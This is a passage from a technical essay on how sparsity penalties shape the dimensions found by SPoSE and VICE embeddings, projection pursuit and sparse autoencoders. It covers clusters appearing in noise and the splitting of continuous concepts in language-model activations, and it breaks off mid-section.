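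The penalty can also sharpen the boundaries of a category. At a minimum of the objective, an object has a positive value on a dimension only if the evidence for it reaches λ. In each triplet that contains the object, a partner's value on the dimension counts as evidence for it when people choose that pair more often than the model predicts, and against it when they choose the pair less often. A rubber duck that people only occasionally group with animals may therefore get an animal value of zero, as weak coefficients do under soft thresholding. In practice the values are close to zero rather than exactly zero, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to noise in the optimisation.

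The number of dimensions therefore depends on the judgements, the penalty and the cut-off for discarding small dimensions. In 11 further runs with different random seeds, Zheng and colleagues obtained between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of these correlated at 0.8 or more with a dimension in another run. A later human embedding, fitted with SPoSE to 4.7 million judgements, has 66 dimensions. More judgements should let finer distinctions survive the penalty, which would explain an increase, but these counts alone can't confirm that this is the cause.

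Zheng and colleagues consider merging partly an advantage. A few combined dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that seem redundant, and very similar dimensions may be impossible to separate with the available data. They also say that merging makes the embedding more reproducible. But if the penalty helps produce the agreement between runs, that agreement is weaker evidence that the dimensions match separate concepts in people's minds.

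### Whether the categories need the penalty

Zheng and colleagues tested how well the embedding predicts object categories, using 318 objects from 23 groups in category norms published decades before the embedding. They gave each object the category of its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity and counted how often this was correct.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | 49 | 84.6% |
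| Dense synset vectors | 50 | 71.3% |
| Dense synset vectors | 300 | 84.6% |
| Sparse, non-negative word vectors (NNSE) | 50 | 33.6% |
| Sparse, non-negative word vectors (NNSE) | 2,500 | 78.6% |

The synset vectors represent word senses and come from text rather than from judgements about photographs. They are dense (almost all their values are non-zero) and can contain negative values. With 300 dimensions, they did exactly as well as SPoSE. Objects of the same category can therefore lie close together without an L1 penalty, and the results for NNSE show that a sparse, non-negative format doesn't guarantee that they will.

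The dense vectors are not a completely neutral comparison, though, because they combine ordinary word vectors with relations from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. Some of the category information may have come from that hierarchy. Fitting the same odd-one-out judgements with and without the L1 penalty, then comparing the categories, would be a cleaner test.

A high score also doesn't show that there are gaps between the categories. For example, 100 points could be scattered along a line with no gaps and labelled in five consecutive stretches of 20. Only the two points next to each of the four borders can have a nearest neighbour from another stretch, so predicting each point's label from its nearest neighbour would be correct for at least 92% of the points. The test therefore shows that the embedding contains information about known categories, but not that these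 categories form clusters.

There is some evidence that differences of degree survive within categories. Zheng and colleagues compared each object's similarity to its category's average vector with ratings of how typical the object is. The median correlation over nine categories was 0.55. It was highest for weapons, at 0.69, but for animals it was −0.14 and not statistically significant. The dense 300-dimensional synset vectors had a median of 0.52, so the sparse embedding did not lose more of this gradation than they did.

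An embedding can predict human similarity judgements without an L1 penalty or a sparse format. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used a different loss to fit a three-dimensional embedding to judgements about 30 items. The embedding predicted 75% of held-out human choices, the same as the average agreement between people. With so few items, we can infer little from this about how 1,854 objects divide up.

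### Replacing the L1 prior

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) replaced the L1 penalty with a different assumption about how the values are distributed. In Bayesian terms, an L1 penalty on non-negative values is an exponential prior, which assumes that values near zero are the most likely and that larger ones are steadily rarer. The penalty also shrinks the large values that matter most for prediction. *VICE* notes that between 6 and 11 dominant dimensions account for most of SPoSE's predictive performance on a given object. It also criticises SPoSE's threshold for discarding dimensions as arbitrary.

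Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE) uses a spike-and-slab prior, which is a mixture of a narrow bell curve at zero, for dimensions irrelevant to an object, and a wide one, for dimensions relevant to some degree. VICE estimates a mean and an uncertainty for each value. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values on it that are reliably above zero.

Muttenthaler and colleagues chose this prior after examining SPoSE's two most important dimensions, whose values had a spike at zero and a wide spread above it rather than an exponential shape. However, thresholding can produce that spike from values that don't have one. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and soft thresholding subtracts 0.5, a quarter of them become exactly zero and the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. SPoSE's objective is more complicated than this, and many objects may really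 be unrelated to a given dimension, but a histogram of penalised estimates can't show whether the spike comes from those objects or from the penalty. The new prior builds in the same division between irrelevant and relevant dimensions.

VICE is therefore a test of one sparse prior against another. The comparison covered three sets of judgements, each with 20 random starts. The last two columns give the average share of dimensions with a counterpart in other runs at a correlation above 0.8:

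| Judgements | Dimensions, VICE | Dimensions, SPoSE | Reproducible, VICE | Reproducible, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 52 | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 22 | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| 36 foods | 5 | 16 | 87.4% | 62.9% |

VICE's gains in reproducibility over SPoSE were statistically significant for objects and foods, but not for adjectives. Predictive accuracy was nearly the same, and on the full object data VICE was correct on 63.8% of the test triplets and SPoSE on 63.7%.

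The food results give the clearest reason not to take the number of dimensions literally. VICE and SPoSE predicted the choices about equally well (69.3% and 69.8%), but VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16. A researcher who treated each dimension as a kind of food would find about three times as many kinds with SPoSE. The methods differ in both the prior and the rule for discarding dimensions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to L1.

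VICE's advantage in prediction was larger when data were scarce. With 5% of the object judgements, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the prior has less influence as the number of judgements grows. This is true of the similarities, which the judgements constrain. But when several sets of axes give exactly the same similarities, the dimensions that appear still depend on the prior, however many judgements there are.

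### Using the same estimator for people and models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on triplets of the same 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. They used the judgements to learn 66-dimensional embeddings. They report that these embeddings were stable and predictive, had interpretable dimensions, and grouped objects by meaning much as human embeddings do. They conclude that the models' representations are not identical to human ones but share fundamental similarities with them.

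These embeddings describe the models' choices, not their activations, so a cluster could correctly describe how a model answers without existing inside the network.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, cite the work as evidence that people and AI systems share a semantic structure. They say the embeddings for people and for the two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, all came from SPoSE. They also raise the possibility that structure shared between embeddings comes from the embedding algorithms.

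Using the same estimator for both sides makes the two embeddings alike in form. Both will be sparse and non-negative, and both will tend to merge similar dimensions. If both have 66 dimensions, that is weak evidence of a shared mental structure, because the number of dimensions depends on the fitting procedure.

The estimator can't produce strong object-by-object agreement between two embeddings from unrelated judgements. Shuffling the object names in one embedding would keep the distribution of values in each dimension but remove any connection to the other embedding. Over 1,854 objects, correlations between such unrelated dimensions would typically be about 0.02 in size. Even the best match among 66 candidates would usually reach only about 0.06, or somewhat more for very sparse dimensions.

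L1 regularisation could increase existing agreement between people and a model. Suppose people's choices support values of 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for four objects on one dimension, and a model's choices support 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.2. A soft threshold of 0.3 turns both lists into 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0. The embeddings then agree perfectly on this dimension, even though the choices supported different values for the last two objects.

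Shuffling the answers before fitting would be a poor control for this. If every pair in a triplet is equally likely to be chosen, the best prediction is one third for each. All-zero vectors give that prediction with no penalty, so SPoSE should return vectors close to zero. A better control would use artificial judgements generated from realistic but continuous similarities, similar to tests with surrogate data. Another option is to fit the real judgements with an estimator that has no sparsity penalty.

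In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues fitted human judgements of 77 concepts with both SPoSE and the crowd-kernel method, which places similar items close together without an L1 penalty. They then used Procrustes analysis to rotate, scale and shift one embedding to fit the other. The fitted embedding explained 99% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.99), so the two methods gave almost the same geometry.

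This is good evidence that the L1 penalty did not create the main similarities between objects in that data set. But the Procrustes score ignores rotation, and L1 can rotate the axes without affecting the similarities. An R² of 0.99 therefore gives little support to the individual dimensions or to groups based on each object's largest dimension. The check also covered only human judgements, and far fewer than 1,854 objects.

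In their main experiment, Studdiford and colleagues used SPoSE for people and the crowd-kernel method for 77 open-weight language models, so that a shared estimator could not inflate the match. They tested 128 objects and collected 35,000 judgements from each model. The best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reached an R² of 0.492 with the human embedding, so some resemblance appears without a shared penalty, though it is far from complete. Given the agreement of 0.99 between estimators, the different methods probably explain little of the shortfall.

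The same experiment found clusters of model judgements without using an L1 penalty, so SPoSE can't be responsible for them. In two-dimensional t-SNE maps, models trained to follow instructions showed tighter semantic categories than models without that training. Studdiford and colleagues describe this as a qualitative observation, and t-SNE can itself exaggerate gaps between groups.

Some comparisons of people and models do not rely on fitting an embedding to both. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* compared the raw choices of people and GPT-4o on images of materials and found 47% agreement, against 33% by chance. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models directly to predict human odd-one-out choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied VICE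 only to the human judgements, to sort triplets by the concept that decides them. Food and animal concepts were easy to recover from the vision networks' representations, but those representations matched human judgements poorly for sports-related and royal objects. Evidence from outside SPoSE therefore supports the broad categories it finds, but more strongly for some dimensions than others.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, used the 66 human SPoSE dimensions to create training data. They removed each dimension in turn and measured how much the predicted choice in a triplet changed. They treated the dimension with the largest effect as the reason for the human choice and had a language model write an explanation based on it. After training on these explanations, three Qwen3-VL models chose the same odd one out as people in 56–57%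 of 453,642 held-out triplets, more often than before this training.

Merging dimensions can change which one is given as the reason for a choice, so better predictions do not confirm that people used the stated reasons. Suppose two duplicate dimensions each add 1 to the similarity of the chosen pair, and a third adds 1.5. The third is given as the reason because removing it has the largest effect. If L1 merges the duplicates, the combined dimension adds 2 and becomes the reason instead, although the predicted choices stay the same.

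## How a search for sparse directions finds structure in noise

SPoSE fits its dimensions to human judgements, which contain real categories. But a method that searches for its own directions can also find groups in pure noise if there are few data points relative to the number of dimensions.

### Fifty points in a hundred dimensions

Fifty points in 100 dimensions, with every coordinate drawn independently from a standard bell curve (Gaussian noise), have no groups. The inner product of each point with a direction w gives 50 numbers, called the projection of the data onto w. A histogram of these numbers shows what the data look like from that direction.

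Now split the points into two groups at random and look for a direction that sends the first group to +1 and the second to −1. If X is the table with one point per row and y is the list of 50 targets, the direction has to satisfy

Xw = y

This is a system of 50 equations with 100 unknowns. The rows of a random X are linearly independent with probability 1, so the system has a solution for each of the roughly 560 trillion possible splits. The same is true of two points in two dimensions. The direction (1, −1) sends (2, 1) to +1 and (1, 2) to −1, while (⅓, ⅓) sends both to +1.

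The data also vary as much along the direction that separates the two groups as along a random one. For n points in d dimensions, the shortest solution has a squared length of about n/(d − n), which is 1 here, so projecting onto a direction of length 1 puts the groups at about +1 and −1. A 51st point would not join either group, because its projection is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, halfway between them.

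Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit. Friedman and Tukey proposed it in 1974 as a way to explore data. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, describe the proposal as looking for the projections that maximise an index of clustering. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that when many high-dimensional points have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, most of their projections look Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. A search therefore has to look for the rare projections that don't look Gaussian, but noise has such projections too.

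Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, prove that a pure-noise direction can score better than one that separates real groups. They study searches that minimise excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 when the values form two equal groups with no spread inside them. Their data have a few dimensions that contain real groups and many that contain only noise. If the number of points n is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some pure-noise direction reaches exactly −2. Real groups have some spread, so the true direction doesn't reach −2 as long as the signal has at most n − 2 dimensions. With fewer noise dimensions, the perfect split disappears, but less extreme false minima remain.

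### More points than dimensions

With more points than dimensions, the system has more equations than unknowns and generally no solution. Montanari and Zhou prove that a projection of Gaussian noise then can't even come arbitrarily close to taking only two values as the numbers of points and dimensions both grow.

A split remains possible with more points if each point only has to fall on its assigned side of zero, with no gap required between the groups. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) cites a classical result that the limit is two points per dimension. In 100 dimensions, a split chosen in advance is almost certain to be possible with 150 points, has a 50% chance of being possible with 200, and is practically impossible with 300.

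Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, work out how the possible projections of Gaussian noise depend on the ratio of samples to dimensions as both numbers grow:

- If dimensions outnumber samples by an ever larger factor, some projection approximates any distribution whatsoever.
- If the ratio settles at a finite value, some distributions become impossible, but various non-Gaussian ones remain.
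- If samples outnumber dimensions by an ever larger factor, every projection looks Gaussian.

They also show that when the number of samples n is no larger than the number of dimensions d, every distribution with a mean square of at most d/n − 1 is possible. For 50 points in 100 dimensions, this limit is 1, which is the mean square of the two groups at +1 and −1.

Bickel and colleagues found one exception. If each direction may use only a few of the original variables, all projections look Gaussian even at a finite ratio. This exception doesn't cover SAEs, because their penalty restricts how many features are active on an input and still lets each decoder direction use every neuron.

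In *Projection pursuit with applications to scRNA sequencing data*, Cui and Zhou (2019) take the first result as a promising sign that projection pursuit can display clusters of cells with different gene expression. But projection pursuit could produce the same picture even if the cells had no types. One of their data sets has 253 cells and 3,576 genes, or 0.07 samples per dimension, which is well within the range where the method can find clusters in noise. In their plots, ordinary principal components kept cells of the same type closer together than projection pursuit did.

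Montanari and Zhou turn the dependence on the ratio into an exact number. They measure how far a projection is from Gaussian by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square shift that would turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussian noise, the largest distance over all directions is

1/√(n/d)

The maximum shift is 1 for one point per dimension, 0.5 for four, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Turning a bell curve into two tight, equal groups takes a shift of at least 0.60. The projection that reaches the maximum is a bell curve with no groups, wider than it should be, along the direction in which the sample happens to vary most.

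An unusual projection may exist but be too hard to find. In *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, Montanari and Zhou (2024) construct an efficient iterative algorithm and describe the non-Gaussian projections it finds. Huang and colleagues go further and determine exactly which projections can be found by searches whose chosen direction changes smoothly with the data. These searches include many gradient-based methods.

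Their answer is simplest when the sign of the projection doesn't matter. We can treat each projected value as the sum of many small random steps. Steps of a standard size, 1, give a bell curve. The search can in effect change the step size depending on the value so far. It produces two groups by making the steps large near zero and smaller as the value approaches either group. But at every moment the mean squared deviation of the step size from 1 can be at most d/n. With four points per dimension, the steps can typically be off by 50%, which lets the search change the shape of the distribution a lot, compared with only 1% at 10,000 points per dimension.

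However, Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) prove in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* that, with enough samples per dimension, a projection that looks non-Gaussian in the sample is also non-Gaussian in the population, for all directions at once. They assume independent samples and do not specify how many are enough.

### Why sparse methods find spikes

A search that minimises kurtosis typically finds two equal groups in noise, but for a fixed spread, an L1 penalty favours a direction that separates a single point from the rest. In the example of 50 points in 100 dimensions, a direction of length 1 can produce any pattern of 50 values whose squares add up to about 50. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty is 50 for two groups at +1 and −1, and about 40 for bell-shaped values. It is smallest, at 7.1, when one point has the value 7.1 and the other 49 are exactly zero.

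Researchers found this artefact in independent component analysis (ICA), a method that treats recorded signals as mixtures of independent sources and tries to separate them. Many versions look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, so ICA is a form of projection pursuit. *Spikes and bumps* (Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário, 1999) describes the artefacts that ICA produces from too few samples. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) shows both spikes and bumps in artificial signals and in recordings of the brain's magnetic field.

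A spike is a component that is nearly flat except at one moment, and it appears when there are few samples or considerable noise. An analyst could mistake it for a brief burst of brain activity. Bumps are wider, and they appear in signals whose power is concentrated in slow fluctuations (a 1/f spectrum). Neighbouring moments in such a signal have similar values, so a direction that produces a large value at one moment tends to produce large values at nearby moments too. Särelä and Vigário consider bumps the more severe problem and argue that it has no solution within the strict ICA model. They suggest more robust estimation or further modelling of the data.

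### How far this reaches sparse autoencoders

SAEs usually have far more data than these examples. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) gives one activation vector. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens, with 2,304-dimensional activation vectors, has about 217,000 samples per dimension. If the activations were independent Gaussian noise, no projection could be further than 0.002 from a bell curve. This limit applies to all directions at once, so a larger dictionary doesn't weaken it. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens (5 million) is therefore very unlikely to come from a direction in which noise happens to have that shape.

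However, the limit is an average over all tokens, so a very small group can still shift a lot. For any k of the 500 million noise tokens, the linear system from the start of this section gives a direction along which they all have the same high value. If that direction has length 1, the value is about √((d − k)/k), while the other tokens' values follow a standard bell curve.

| Tokens in the chosen group | Height of the group | Other tokens expected to reach that height |
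|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 4.7 | about 670 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | about 63 million |

A feature with a threshold just below 6.7 could thus fire on 50 arbitrary tokens and almost certainly on nothing else, even with half a billion samples. An arbitrary group of 100 tokens can no longer be separated from the rest, and a group of 1,000 is far from separable. The risk for a rare feature depends on how the number of tokens it fires on compares with the dimension, and here it is limited to features that fire on a few dozen tokens.

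These figures show that such directions exist. It is less clear whether training finds them, because an SAE minimises a loss over all tokens rather than searching for the most striking direction. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 1. Reconstructing the 50 tokens along their special direction removes about 2,250 units of squared error in total, while a feature that reconstructs one ordinary direction whenever the value along it is positive removes about 250 million. But the rare feature removes 45 units each time it fires, compared with 1 for the common feature. A tight limit on the number of active features therefore favours the rare feature more than reconstruction alone would.

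Testing a feature of this kind on fresh data shows that it is spurious. The feature for the 50 chosen tokens would almost certainly never fire on another 500 million tokens of noise. But discarding it does not recover a concept that training missed. Grozavescu and Girolami found this when they searched one part of their data and checked the result on another. With 12,800 points for checking, the true direction scored better than the false one the search had proposed, but the search had never proposed the true direction. With only 800, the false direction could still score better by chance.

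Tokens from the same document can't be counted as independent samples, because they share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of tokens by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between them. If a feature fires on 5,000 tokens, 250 in each of 20 documents, and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 190. The same situation produces bumps in ICA, and the feature may describe a few documents rather than a general concept. Testing it on other passages from those documents wouldn't reveal this, so the fresh data should come from different documents.

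The same correction matters little for frequent features. With documents of 1,000 tokens and a ρ of 0.1, the 500 million tokens count as about 5 million, which still gives about 2,150 samples per dimension and a maximum distance of 0.02 from a bell curve. These figures are rough, because real activations are not Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction and ρ will differ between directions, but the margin is large enough that frequent features should still be safe.

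However, SAEs are safe only from directions that look structured by chance. An SAE can still split an ordinary projection in two, as soft thresholding does on the quarter circle, and more training data would not prevent that.

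## How sparse autoencoders divide continuous concepts among features

In the quarter-circle example, two fixed atoms divide a continuous range in two. An SAE learns its atoms, so it can also assign more of them to a range than reconstruction requires. An L1 penalty favours this because the penalty for reconstructing an input is lowest when a single atom points in the same direction as the input.

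### Why a spare feature lowers the loss

When all atoms have length 1 and all coefficients are non-negative, a reconstruction can't be longer than the sum of its coefficients. Its length equals that sum only if the active atoms all point the same way. A single aligned atom therefore has the lowest L1 penalty for a given reconstruction, which is why the one-atom code for the input (4, 3) had a lower L1 penalty than the two-atom code in the first example.

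*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) extends this argument to the extreme case, where the dictionary is wide enough to give every data point its own atom. Doing so achieves the lowest possible loss, so features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If several points lie on the same ray from the SAE's bias, one atom can represent them all, so fewer atoms are needed.

The gains shrink quickly, though. Suppose points are spread evenly around a whole circle of radius 1, λ is 0.1, and each point gets the best possible code under the sparse coding objective. The average cost is then:

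| Atoms around the circle | Angle between neighbours | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.1175 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.0997 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.0955 |
| Unlimited | 0° | 0.0950 |

Four atoms are enough to reconstruct every point, apart from shrinkage. Using eight lowers the loss by 15%, and using 24 lowers it by another 4%. Adding any number of atoms beyond that can lower it by only about 0.5% more.

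Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a compact set of atoms is not a minimum of the L1 objective when the dictionary has a spare atom. They start with d orthogonal atoms that span a d-dimensional concept. Soft thresholding shrinks each active coefficient by λ, so when all d are active, the residual has length λ√d. In two dimensions, an input with both coordinates above λ leaves the residual (λ, λ), whose inner product with an unused atom at 45° is 1.41λ. In an optimal L1 code, an unused atom's inner product with the residual can be at most λ, so the best code must use this atom. Turning a spare atom towards the diagonal therefore lowers the loss.

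Dalili and Mahdavi guarantee only a small reduction in loss because they hold the old coefficients fixed. For the point at 45° with λ = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.0009. If the old coefficients can change too, the loss falls from 0.131 to 0.095, a reduction about 40 times as large.

They also argue that splitting stops once every direction lies within an angle of about λ/t of some atom, where t is the input's length. But on the circle, splitting never quite stops. For an input midway between two atoms separated by an angle δ, the remainder has length λ/cos(δ/2), which is greater than λ however close the atoms are, so adding an atom between them always helps a little. This agrees with *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*.

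### What trained SAEs do on a circle

These derivations assume the best possible code for every input, which a one-pass encoder may not be able to compute. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In the solutions they show, for 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature fires on one arc, and larger dictionaries cover the circle with more sparsely firing features. The loss fell slightly as the dictionary grew and levelled off only after dozens of features. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 features.

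The circle has no gaps, so sorting its points by their most active feature produces groups that don't exist in the data. The number of groups depends on how many features the SAE had available for the circle.

In a real SAE, these features could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model this competition with two power laws. The loss on a concept with n features falls as n^(−β), and the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, adding features to common concepts eventually reduces the loss more than representing rare concepts does. The number of concepts with at least one feature then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) for a dictionary of N features. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, roughly the β they measured on spheres in six to eight dimensions, a dictionary ten times as large represents only five times as many concepts. In one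 simulation, so many features went to a single continuous concept that a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

However, the tiling stopped when the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think these features form a basis, with one for each direction along each axis. They regard this as arguably their most important observation, since a concept's strength probably varies in real networks too. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at the same point.

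A likely explanation is that ReLU and JumpReLU features have flat boundaries, which can't select the same narrow range of angles at every length. For example, a feature whose boundary is 0.45 from the centre covers 52° of the circle at length 0.5 and 154° at length 2. TopK features can respond to wedges, so varying lengths may not stop a TopK SAE from tiling, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test one. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof doesn't settle the question, because it assumes ideal codes and inputs of a single length.

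Very fine tiling should also leave many nearly parallel decoder directions. With 24 atoms spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found few. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, the neighbour did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. An L1 SAE that they trained on Inception-v1, an image recognition network, had a larger share of nearly parallel directions. Some of these may be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does not discourage. This check could miss coarser tiling, since neighbours among eight atoms on a circle have a similarity of only 0.71.

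### How many directions a curved concept needs

The number of tiles also depends on how many features may fire together for one concept. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound for a concept whose points have length t and fill a patch of a sphere in d dimensions. If each point may use at most k atoms, with k less than d, then rebuilding every point with an error of at most ε takes at least

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

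atoms, where C doesn't depend on t or ε. The proof compares areas. The points within ε of what k atoms can span form a thin band on the sphere, and the bands from all sets of k atoms must together cover the patch.

If each point on a circle is reconstructed from one atom with a non-negative coefficient, and the error can be up to 10% of the radius, each atom covers 11.5° and the whole circle requires 32 atoms. Reducing the allowed error to 1% raises this to 315. But if two atoms can be active at once, three atoms spaced 120° apart reconstruct the whole circle exactly. On a sphere in three dimensions, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the lower bound on the number of atoms by 100 if each point uses one atom, and by about 3 if it uses two.

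The bound doesn't cover a curve that winds through many dimensions, because such a curve doesn't fill a patch of a sphere. If each point is reconstructed from a single atom, reducing the error on a smooth curve tenfold takes only about ten times as many atoms, whatever the number of dimensions. This matters for concepts such as temperature, where a single quantity varies.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs with 256 features on a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions. ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs (Gated SAEs determine whether a feature fires separately from how strongly) covered the circle and the helix with many narrow, overlapping features. They also coloured each point by its closest decoder direction and found tens to hundreds of these directions per shape. That measure exaggerates the splitting, because even a compact basis of four directions would divide the circle into four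 colours.

Their proposed remedy gives each unit a block of several decoder directions and penalises the block as a whole. They prove that, for a single concept and a suitable penalty, the best solution keeps the whole concept in one block, but training may not reach it, and other block methods have different objectives. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), blocks also split continuous shapes, though less often than SAEs do, so giving each unit a single direction is not the only cause of splitting. When a shape split, it almost always ended up in exactly two blocks, which began to specialise on it at around the same time and then became almost orthogonal.

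### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE could therefore represent a continuous concept with a compact basis, many narrow tiles, or something in between. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) names and defines these cases. It models an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present. A manifold here is a smooth low-dimensional shape, such as a line or a circle. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an embedding dimension of 2, even though a single angle specifies a point on it.

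- **Capture** means that one fixed group of atoms, no larger than the embedding dimension, rebuilds every point of the shape to within a chosen error.
- **Shattering** means that different atoms cover different regions with little overlap, so moving along the shape switches one atom off and another on.
- **Dilution** means that several atoms fire at each point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no group as small as the embedding dimension accounts for the whole shape.

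Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a circle. An SAE that uses 24 features, each active for one hour, shatters the circle. An SAE that uses 60 features, each active for three hours, dilutes it, and an average of 7.5 features fire at any time.

Capture is a strict standard for an SAE. With non-negative coefficients, two atoms can represent only points in the wedge between them, so representing a circle around the origin takes at least three atoms. A basis like the one Michaud and colleagues describe uses four. An SAE can therefore fail to achieve capture even if it doesn't divide the circle finely. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse coding algorithm achieves capture if the dictionary contains the right atoms, reconstructs the shape well and meets an incoherence condition. A trained encoder has no such guarantee, even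 when the dictionary meets these conditions.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these definitions on artificial data with known shapes. The benchmark has 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments). Each manifold lies in its own random directions in a 128-dimensional space, and all have the same typical size. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on 2 million of these activations, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

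The capture score is the share of a manifold's variance explained by the few atoms whose directions best fit it, using only those atoms' coefficients. The score was highest near k = 4. With fewer active atoms, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each manifold was split into fragments. Redundant atoms fired at every point when many more were active (dilution).

The peak at k = 4 is puzzling. The manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing four at once should take about 10 active atoms. The statistical method described below gave the clearest groups when k was between about 8 and 16, a range that includes 10. The best value of k therefore depends on the measure, and k = 4 may be better for partial reconstruction than for capture in the strict sense.

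The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model is thought to be, because its 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total and 128 are available. Every SAE in the sweep was a TopK SAE, so the experiment varies the limit on active atoms but doesn't test the L1 penalty.

### Five kinds of SAE on a language model

For a trained network, Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They trained SAEs on 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens. The SAEs were of five types (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and had either 32,768 or 65,536 features. The main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

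To find continuous concepts, researchers varied one quantity within each set of prompts. One set stated 150 different outdoor temperatures in Fahrenheit, another used roughly 900 colour codes, and others gave people's ages or calendar years. The main principal components of the activations showed smooth shapes: a line for temperature and age, a helix for years, and a curved bowl for colours.

No small group of SAE features captured these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of features was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime, where the geometry is preserved but spread over many partly redundant features.

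Individual features responded to only part of a range, and their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Examined one by one, these features look like separate categories of years, although together they trace a single helix.

L1 and TopK SAEs divide the space around a concept differently. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three main dimensions of the weekday activations and coloured each point by its most active feature. The L1 SAE separated the days with flat boundaries, while the TopK SAE separated them by angle. If a network represented temperature purely as distance along one direction, for example, an L1 SAE could add features that start to fire at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A TopK encoder without biases would rank its features in the same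 order at every temperature, so it couldn't divide the range this way. Both types can divide a circle among several features, since the angle changes around it.

The study gives only weak evidence about how much the L1 penalty itself contributes to dilution. The curve of explained variance is an average over concepts and SAE types. Only two of the five L1 SAEs passed the 85% threshold. At the same dictionary size, the one with λ = 0.1 explained 96% of the variance and the one with λ = 0.03 explained 87%, which is odd because a stronger penalty normally makes reconstruction worse. The study does support the conclusion that tiling isn't specific to L1, since it also appeared in SAEs without an L1 penalty.

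### Couplings between features

Cosine similarity between decoder directions is a natural way to regroup features that represent a single concept, but it can miss some of them. The atoms of a compact basis may be at right angles to each other, just as unrelated atoms may be. When eight atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.71, but atoms two steps apart have a similarity of 0 and opposite atoms have a similarity of −1.

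Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which features fire together. They set s_i to +1 if feature i is active on an input and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

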